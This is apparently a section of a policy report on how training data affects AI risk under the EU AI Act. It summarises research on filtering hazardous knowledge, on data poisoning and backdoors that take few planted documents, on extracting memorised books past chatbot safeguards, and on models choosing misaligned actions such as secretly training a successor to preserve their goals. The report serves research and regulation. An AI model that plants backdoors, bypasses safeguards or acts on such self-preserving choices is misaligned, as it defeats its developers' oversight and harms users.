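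Matching words also misses reworded or translated test questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by training a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions. Its scores on those tests were comparable to GPT-4's, although it was a far weaker model. They also found that two widely used training collections contained 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, the programming test. Synthetic data makes such contamination harder to avoid, because a model that has seen a test question may produce a variant of it when asked to write exercises.

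Benchmark scores can rise without any test questions leaking into the training data if developers choose data that resembles the tests. In a 2024 study of more than 50 models, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer models did better than older ones trained with the same compute on MMLU and GSM8K. When they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. The older models seem to have had much of the necessary ability but little training on that type of question.

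This finding weakens all the estimates of how much better data has improved models. Some of the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han measured could come from newer data sets containing more text that resembles exam questions, since most of their ten tests are multiple-choice. Fine-tuning each of their models on the same practice questions would show how much of the gain came from this. Better exam technique is a real but narrow gain, and it is not a reason to consider a model a greater systemic risk.

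### The supply of human-written text

Data size can distinguish between future models only if developers can keep adding text. In 2022, Epoch AI researchers forecast that high-quality language data would probably run out before 2026. They revised this in 2024, partly because filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and other edited text, and because developers can repeat data a few times with little loss. They now estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, a single training run would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

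The earlier forecast was too pessimistic. The largest count in the table, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, is about 13% of the central estimate, even with images and video included. Many published totals also include synthetic text, so the share of human writing used is smaller. Leading companies may use far more, but they do not publish their counts.

How soon the stock of text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2,700 times the AI Act's threshold. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, as in some smaller models, the same text would be enough for a training run of only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 27 times the threshold. Developers who want cheap, compact models will therefore reach the limit much earlier.

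Patel and Han regard synthetic data as the main uncertainty. Data can continue to drive progress if synthetic data greatly extends the supply. Otherwise, developers will have to get more out of the text they already have, and better selection offers limited gains. In both cases, the number of tokens will become less informative, because companies that have used most of the public web will have similar amounts of human text. Their models will differ because of how the companies select, repeat and rewrite that text, what private data they can buy, and how they train the models after pretraining.

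## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge from training data

Researchers can also run controlled experiments to test whether text on a hazardous subject gives a model a dangerous capability. They train one model with documents on that subject and another with other text in their place.

Researchers then test the filtered and unfiltered models on the hazardous subject and on general knowledge. If the filtered model scores lower only on the hazardous subject, removing the text very probably caused the difference. Finally, they fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject and measure how much training it needs to match the unfiltered one. This step matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

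Small models contain too little information about weapons for a direct test, and publishing such a test would be risky. Most experiments therefore use substitute topics, such as general medicine or published virology.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text from DataComp-LM, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material. Each run took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/320 of the AI Act's threshold. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

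EleutherAI's project summary, *Deep Ignorance*, describes a filter with two stages. The first searches over 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier identifies which of the remaining documents are actually about the hazardous subject. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

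The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list matched, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last. Using the classifier in the last stage reduced that stage's share to 4.96%. A much more lenient classifier, used in both stages, reduced the shares to 0.94% in the main stage and 2.02% in the last.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts as a harmless proxy for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on this test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version, which never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives about 25% on both versions.

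| Filter in main stage / last stage | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list / word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list / both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, they lost 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the remaining margin. General ability hardly changed. The average score rose from 56.1 to 57.9, but almost all of the rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that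 filtering improves a model.

The filtered models also resisted further training better than models with other safeguards, even when the team fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the hazardous material over about 10,000 steps. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of those other safeguards, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test, but quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

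This barrier is still low in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the data to be harder to obtain than the compute. Creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

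Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

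The team also tried adding false documents about the hazardous subject to teach the model wrong answers. This had no clear benefit and often raised the hazard score, perhaps because the false text still made the model familiar with the vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with active suppression. While pretraining on filtered text, they periodically adjusted the model's parameters to make medical text harder for it to predict. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

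Anthropic tested a filter of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, with and without text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on the hazard test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, that is a third of what the model knew:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

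Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The reduction in hazardous knowledge was smaller than in Deep Ignorance, though the models and tests differ and Anthropic did not publish the model size. Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier does not always make a good filter. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by one that needed less. The combination slightly increased hazardous knowledge. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

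### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long article about farming may contain two sentences about a disease. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep those sentences or delete the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens. They tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, a deliberately difficult boundary. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

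One experiment compared two methods of filtering individual tokens from training data. Masking lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model cannot read them either. A classifier with 224 million parameters chose which tokens to filter. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

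Filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford expressed this as a compute slowdown, the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. It is the ratio of the filtered model's training compute to the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. At 20 tokens per parameter, that model takes about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. After token removal, it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their smallest model would have used about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be an extrapolation beyond the models they trained, which makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

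Other tests also showed a large loss. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and a language model acting as judge rated their answers to health questions at least ten times less correct. Scores fell slightly in biology and did not noticeably fall in other subjects.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters when they kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suggest that a small model improves on a specialist subject mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can get from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so its progress depends on specialist documents. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

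### Protein models

Protein language models are among the most relevant AI models for biological risk. Instead of ordinary text, they learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by filling in hidden parts of each sequence. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, among other things. Developers usually release them with open weights, and several developers have removed viral data from the training set as a precaution.

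In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested that precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models based on ESM-2, a widely used design, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model processed about 315 billion tokens. The narrowest filter removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

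Filtering again had more effect on larger models. The measure for predicting mutations is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered it by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion, but made no significant difference in smaller models. Scaling from the smallest to the largest model raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one. These figures are averages, and much of the damage was concentrated in one family of viruses, while some others were hardly affected.

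Fine-tuning even the largest model on the removed proteins restored its performance with at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs less than $80 on rented chips. Pretraining took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP (using C ≈ 6ND), so undoing the filter took less than half a percent as much compute. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run on the scale of those in Deep Ignorance would cost about $50. The main difference is access to data. O'Brien and colleagues were counting on limited access as an obstacle, but it largely disappears for proteins because most protein sequences are public.

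The studies differ on whether removed knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. Larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens relative to their pretraining data in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but more in the protein study. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, whereas the protein models all had the same amount. The total compute needed to restore the protein models rose with model size, but nobody has measured it for a model close to the frontier.

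### The cost to legitimate science

The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with that needed to misuse a virus, so a filter may remove useful science along with dangerous material. In Anthropic's experiment, performance in chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive. Deep Ignorance's strictest filter removed about nine times as many documents in the main training stage as its most lenient one, and many of them were presumably harmless. Average scores on general tests may not reflect losses that would matter to a working virologist.

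A developer could offer the public a filtered model and trusted laboratories a complete one, but training both from scratch is expensive. Roland and colleagues tested a cheaper method. They added small modules to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training text on a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. Switching off a module then removed most of the model's knowledge of that subject. One training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as it was after filtering.

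The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a 2025 paper on localising knowledge, identifies accurate labelling at scale as a critical problem for filters, because mislabelled documents end up in the training data. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the filtered model performed as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, apparently because a module that already handles a subject also absorbs much of the unlabelled text about it.

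Neither method can separate the good and bad uses of the same knowledge. If a dangerous skill consists mostly of ordinary laboratory skills, removing it will damage those too. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may sometimes be impossible.

### Inference and retrieval

A capable model might work out what a filter removed, or look it up. There is some evidence for the first possibility in the protein study, where Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed clearly ahead. Permitted data can therefore rebuild part of a missing skill, at least when the removed and remaining material follow similar rules. Facts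 about a particular event or procedure are probably harder to infer.

Online search is the more immediate problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, notes that it can restore capabilities a developer kept out of training, which limits what filtering can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model's help. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model may also explain difficult papers and combine information from them.

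Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the benefit of filtering will reverse at very large scale. A strong enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They argue that filtering would still help, because such a model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving monitoring software more chances to detect it. That works only if the reasoning is visible and the developer controls access to the model, since someone running an open-weight model can turn the monitor off.

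### Marking passages instead of deleting them

Another objection is that a model needs to know a hazardous subject to refuse the right questions. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) of the South Korean company Naver taught models this knowledge but restricted its use. They continued the pretraining of existing models on hazardous biology, inserting a marker before the dangerous sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Public users never get the marker, so the models should refuse their hazardous questions.

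The main test used Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open-weight model. These are the results for the original model, the marking method, ordinary refusal training, and RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model forget a subject:

| Method | Hazard test | Average of general and biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Marking | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

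Scores can fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training was the safest method on this test but made the model much less useful. When the models had to write their own answers, the marked model refused 87.9% of hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. Judges found potentially usable hazardous details in 6.9% of its responses to hazardous questions, compared with 45.0% for the original model.

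Lee and colleagues did not include a model trained on filtered data, so the experiment does not show that marking is better than deleting. Marking also leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model. Lee and colleagues assume the provider keeps the weights private, so the method offers no protection once anyone can download and retrain the model.

Rathi and Radford's results also complicate the claim that ignorance makes refusal worse. After token removal, their model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Even the token-filtered models could recognise medicine as an unfamiliar subject but had trouble telling its branches apart. The two studies are compatible if deletion suits subjects that nobody should discuss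 with the model, and marking suits subjects where only some questions are acceptable.

### Censorship

Filtering methods that remove virology from training data can remove political history just as well. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building better tools for censors. They cite reports that Chinese developers use lists of forbidden keywords to clean training data, and that the Communist Party's newspaper has assembled a corpus of approved text for training models. Studies have also found that Western models give censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, probably because state censorship has shaped the text available in that language.

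Of the methods examined, filtering is the hardest to misuse, because it requires control over pretraining and a lot of money. It is also the most thorough. Users can sometimes trick a model into answering a question it would normally refuse, but they can't extract knowledge of an event that was never in its training data.

Ball and Hackemann propose three safeguards that would let safety research continue: giving independent auditors access to developers' data and policies, creating public tests for suppressed information, and maintaining a choice of competing models. They also discuss the view that the danger is exaggerated, since governments can already ban models and courts in liberal democracies can restrain abuse. That argument is weakest where courts are not independent. Any EU rule that encourages filters should also require developers to record the subjects they remove, because without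 that record nobody outside the company could tell a biosecurity filter from a political one.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Several leading developers filter hazardous material, but they publish little about it. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity content from the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to their model card. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a related OpenAI paper, adds that the company reduced several biology-related data sets by about half. The documentation for GPT-5, the company's later flagship, mentions "advanced data filtering processes" for personal information and classifiers for harmful content, but does not state how much data OpenAI removed.

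In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filters had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies keep these details private because of competition and copyright risks. Publishing a filter's design could also help someone evade it, but that is a weaker reason to withhold the amount removed or the scores before and after filtering.

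The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, describes careful curation of training data as currently the safeguard "hardest to strip out after release". It calls for shared filters for weapons-related content. Shared filters would spare smaller developers much of the work, but a mistake in one could affect many models at once.

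### Equal size and quality, different risk

Officials cannot distinguish the data sets in these experiments under point (b) of Annex XIII if they look only at size and general quality. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the same number of tokens. The filtered data that produced the best general average, 57.9 compared with 56.1, also lowered the average hazard score from 39.7 to 30.4. On the predictor reading of the Act, the slightly better general result would make the filtered data look slightly more worrying, when it should look less worrying for biological risk.

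An official would need to know how much text a data set contains on particular subjects, and that amount can be tiny. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, the four specialist subjects together had only 1% as many tokens as the general text. Removing 0.11% of the entries from a protein model's training data made the model measurably worse at predicting viral proteins.

Records of the training data can also reveal differences between models that ordinary tests of the finished models miss. In Deep Ignorance, a model with circuit breaking and a model trained on filtered data both had low hazard scores, but a little harmless fine-tuning undid only the circuit breaking. Knowing which model had never seen the hazardous material would have helped to predict this. An evaluator with access to the weights could find the difference more directly by fine-tuning both models, without relying on the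 developer's records. The records are less informative for a closed model connected to a search engine, because the model can read what the filter removed.

Hazardous training data would not by itself justify designation, because the model's capabilities or impact must still match the high-impact class. Removing the data also does not make a model safe in every respect, since a frontier model trained without biology data could still pose a systemic risk through its skill at cyberattacks. These experiments remove knowledge of particular subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against unwanted tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests.

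## Experiments and incidents involving flawed or hostile training data

Knowledge of weapons or viruses is a capability, so the filtering experiments are compatible with the view that data matters in Annex XIII mainly because it predicts capability. Treating data as a hazard in its own right would require evidence that flawed data can make a model harmful without making it more capable. Such evidence exists, though much of it comes from small models and simple behaviours.

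Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a catalogue for people writing standards and codes of practice under the AI Act. Its entries on data include four sources of risk: web collections too large to filter thoroughly, poor documentation when organisations share data, changes to data by people who don't know the subject, and weak quality control during collection. The catalogue defines a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, which is broader than the Code of Practice's use of the term and can include data. It does not rank the four entries, which mostly describe how flaws get into a data set or go unnoticed there. Experiments are needed to find out how those flaws affect a model.

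### Planted documents

Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful material in training data. Researchers mostly study backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Earlier studies assumed an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens of planted text, far more than most attackers could produce and distribute.

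Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

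The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 planted documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard data set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. One likely reason the smaller share was enough is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of planted documents also mattered more than their share when the team varied the amount of clean data for a model of fixed size.

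Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The resulting model did about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

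Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest training run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/490 of the AI Act's threshold. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, but the team did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planted behaviour could survive later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, more strongly in the larger ones. The lowest share of poisoned data tested still amounted to 2,500 documents, and at that level the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour.

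The amount of clean data can matter too. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the effect of 500 poisoned examples faded once there was enough clean data that the average batch contained less than one of them. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted alongside up to 400,000 clean ones. Adding clean data can sometimes even make poisoning more effective, as one small model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples did not show the planted behaviour at all.

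Damage to a model's general quality is a different matter, because it grows with the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ k × ε^a

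Here ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and k and a are fitted values that vary with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training objective responded smoothly to small amounts of corruption, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. To explain this, the researchers propose that rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the corrupted data but also loses some of that information.

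The difference between the two kinds of damage matters more to a regulator than the exact exponent. A few hundred planted documents in a collection of 260 billion tokens can be enough to create a backdoor, but they would hardly change the collection's average quality, so an assessment of average quality would almost certainly miss them.

### Verbatim recall

Models can memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them word for word. This can violate privacy if the passage is personal, or copyright if it comes from a protected work.

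In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied what causes memorisation by inserting book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose which texts to insert and how often, from once to 256 times, so they could attribute differences in recall to repetition rather than to some passages being easier to remember. They trained both sizes on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained versions without the inserted texts for comparison.

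Recall increased with repetition, and the larger models needed fewer copies. When a biography appeared 16 times in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always identify a missing personal detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply the personal details.

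For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. Larger data sets therefore offer some protection against the memorisation of personal text, but little against the simplest backdoors. This may be because a backdoor needs only one general association, which a model can learn from hundreds of different documents, while verbatim recall requires an exact sequence of words.

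Timing also affected memorization. The final model had not memorized the inserted texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. Placing them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive text early. This may be awkward in practice, since developers often save their best text for the end.

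Deduplication is another defence against memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites research in which models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, found no verbatim recall in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, even for passages repeated up to 128 times. The developers left selected tokens out of the loss calculation, so the models never learned to predict every word of a passage in sequence.

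Many released models lack this protection. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. If this was at least 0.1%, they counted the passage as memorised. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because it requires a typical probability of 87% for each token:

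0.871⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001

By this measure, most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

Commercial chatbots have additional safeguards, which do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. These percentages are not typical, because the team mostly chose books that Llama had memorised well, and most of its experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The paper also mentions a German ruling against OpenAI, then under appeal, that memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright regardless of what the model outputs.

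### Text about misbehaving AI

Training data can also affect what a model tends to do. The web contains many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on them might learn to predict that AI assistants, including itself, behave this way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on the same data with most text about AI removed. Two more models learned from the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

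The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned (contrary to what the developers intend), such as secretly training a successor to preserve the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

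| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The rise from 45% to 51% brought the model to about the 50% expected from random guessing, and the bad examples had no effect on the other questions. The good examples had a large effect on both sets of questions. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including much general discussion of AI, so it is unclear which removed text was responsible.

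Part of the effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure made the behaviour easier to correct later. But when the team added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

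The models were small, answered simple questions and had no reinforcement learning, and most conditions had only one training run, so the results may not predict what a capable agent would do over a long task. The good examples also lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, depending on when the team added them. This fits the hazard reading of the Act, because the models with worse tendencies were not less capable.

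Flawed data can have a stronger effect in fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples to pretraining did not prevent harmful behavior from spreading in this way.

### Bias and gaps in language coverage

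Researchers can study bias more easily when they control which opinions appear in a model's training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short texts favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to a statement when it favoured the promoted company.

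For the largest model, this share rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when the biased text made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 520,000 tokens. With a hundred times as much biased text, it rose to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the bias, leaving the model only 2 to 3 percentage points above a clean one. Smaller models kept more of the bias. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, which larger models kept more. The studies tested different behaviours, so they need not all show the same pattern.

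In 2023 Feng, Park and colleagues tested the effects of political bias in training data by continuing the pretraining of two older language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' political leanings shifted, and so did their ability to detect hate speech. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against groups such as Black or LGBTQ people, while models trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people or men. An online platform that used such a model for moderation could unintentionally protect some users less well than others.

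Missing text can also cause unequal performance across languages. In a 2023 study, Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 10,000 small models covering about 250 languages. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages could help a language with little data as much as increasing its own text by about a third. Adding too much made results worse. Text in other languages can therefore fill only part of the gap for languages such as Maltese or Irish.

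Smaller languages may also be more exposed to memorisation and manipulation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research in which, among similar languages, models tended to memorise more text in those with less training data. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily flood the web in a language with few pages. A model could seem well trained in English and still be unreliable, or easy to manipulate, in several of the EU's official languages.

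### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public list of over five billion links to images on the web, with captions. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the data set and released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

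The presence of illegal material was therefore well established, although LAION had used automatic filters. The effect of this material on the models is less certain. The confirmed images were a tiny share of the data, and a model can produce new abuse images by combining what it has learned from legal pornography with ordinary pictures of children. The Stanford report acknowledged this, but raised the concern that repeated images of the same victims could make a model more likely to reproduce their likeness. Nobody has published a controlled experiment that separates the two causes, and for legal and ethical reasons nobody is likely to.

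### Propaganda for models to absorb

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers and are awkward to use, the group suspected that they might be intended for the software that collects text for AI models.

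NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 with questions about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites. The researchers attributed most of these cases to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

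There is little dispute that the network has published a large volume of articles or that chatbots sometimes repeat false claims. How often chatbots do this, and whether the network was designed to influence AI models, is still disputed. Neither test shows that the articles changed a model during training, because many chatbots search the web before answering and may have found the claims there. If so, filtering the training data would not fix the problem, but better selection of search results might.

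### One source, many models

A flaw in one data set can spread widely when many developers use it. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind the Olmo 3 models, and all of the documents in DataComp-LM and FineWeb. Several developers also used Books3 and LAION-5B.

To estimate how much planted text could get through, Graf and colleagues simulated additions to the comment sections of web pages in Common Crawl. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the added comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for Dolma 3:

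0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Planted comments could therefore reach the training data through at most about 0.13% of pages, nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Reaching that limit would require someone to plant text on every page with comments. The team tested only one set of filters. Text in automated adverts did not get through, because Common Crawl's copies of web pages do not contain it.

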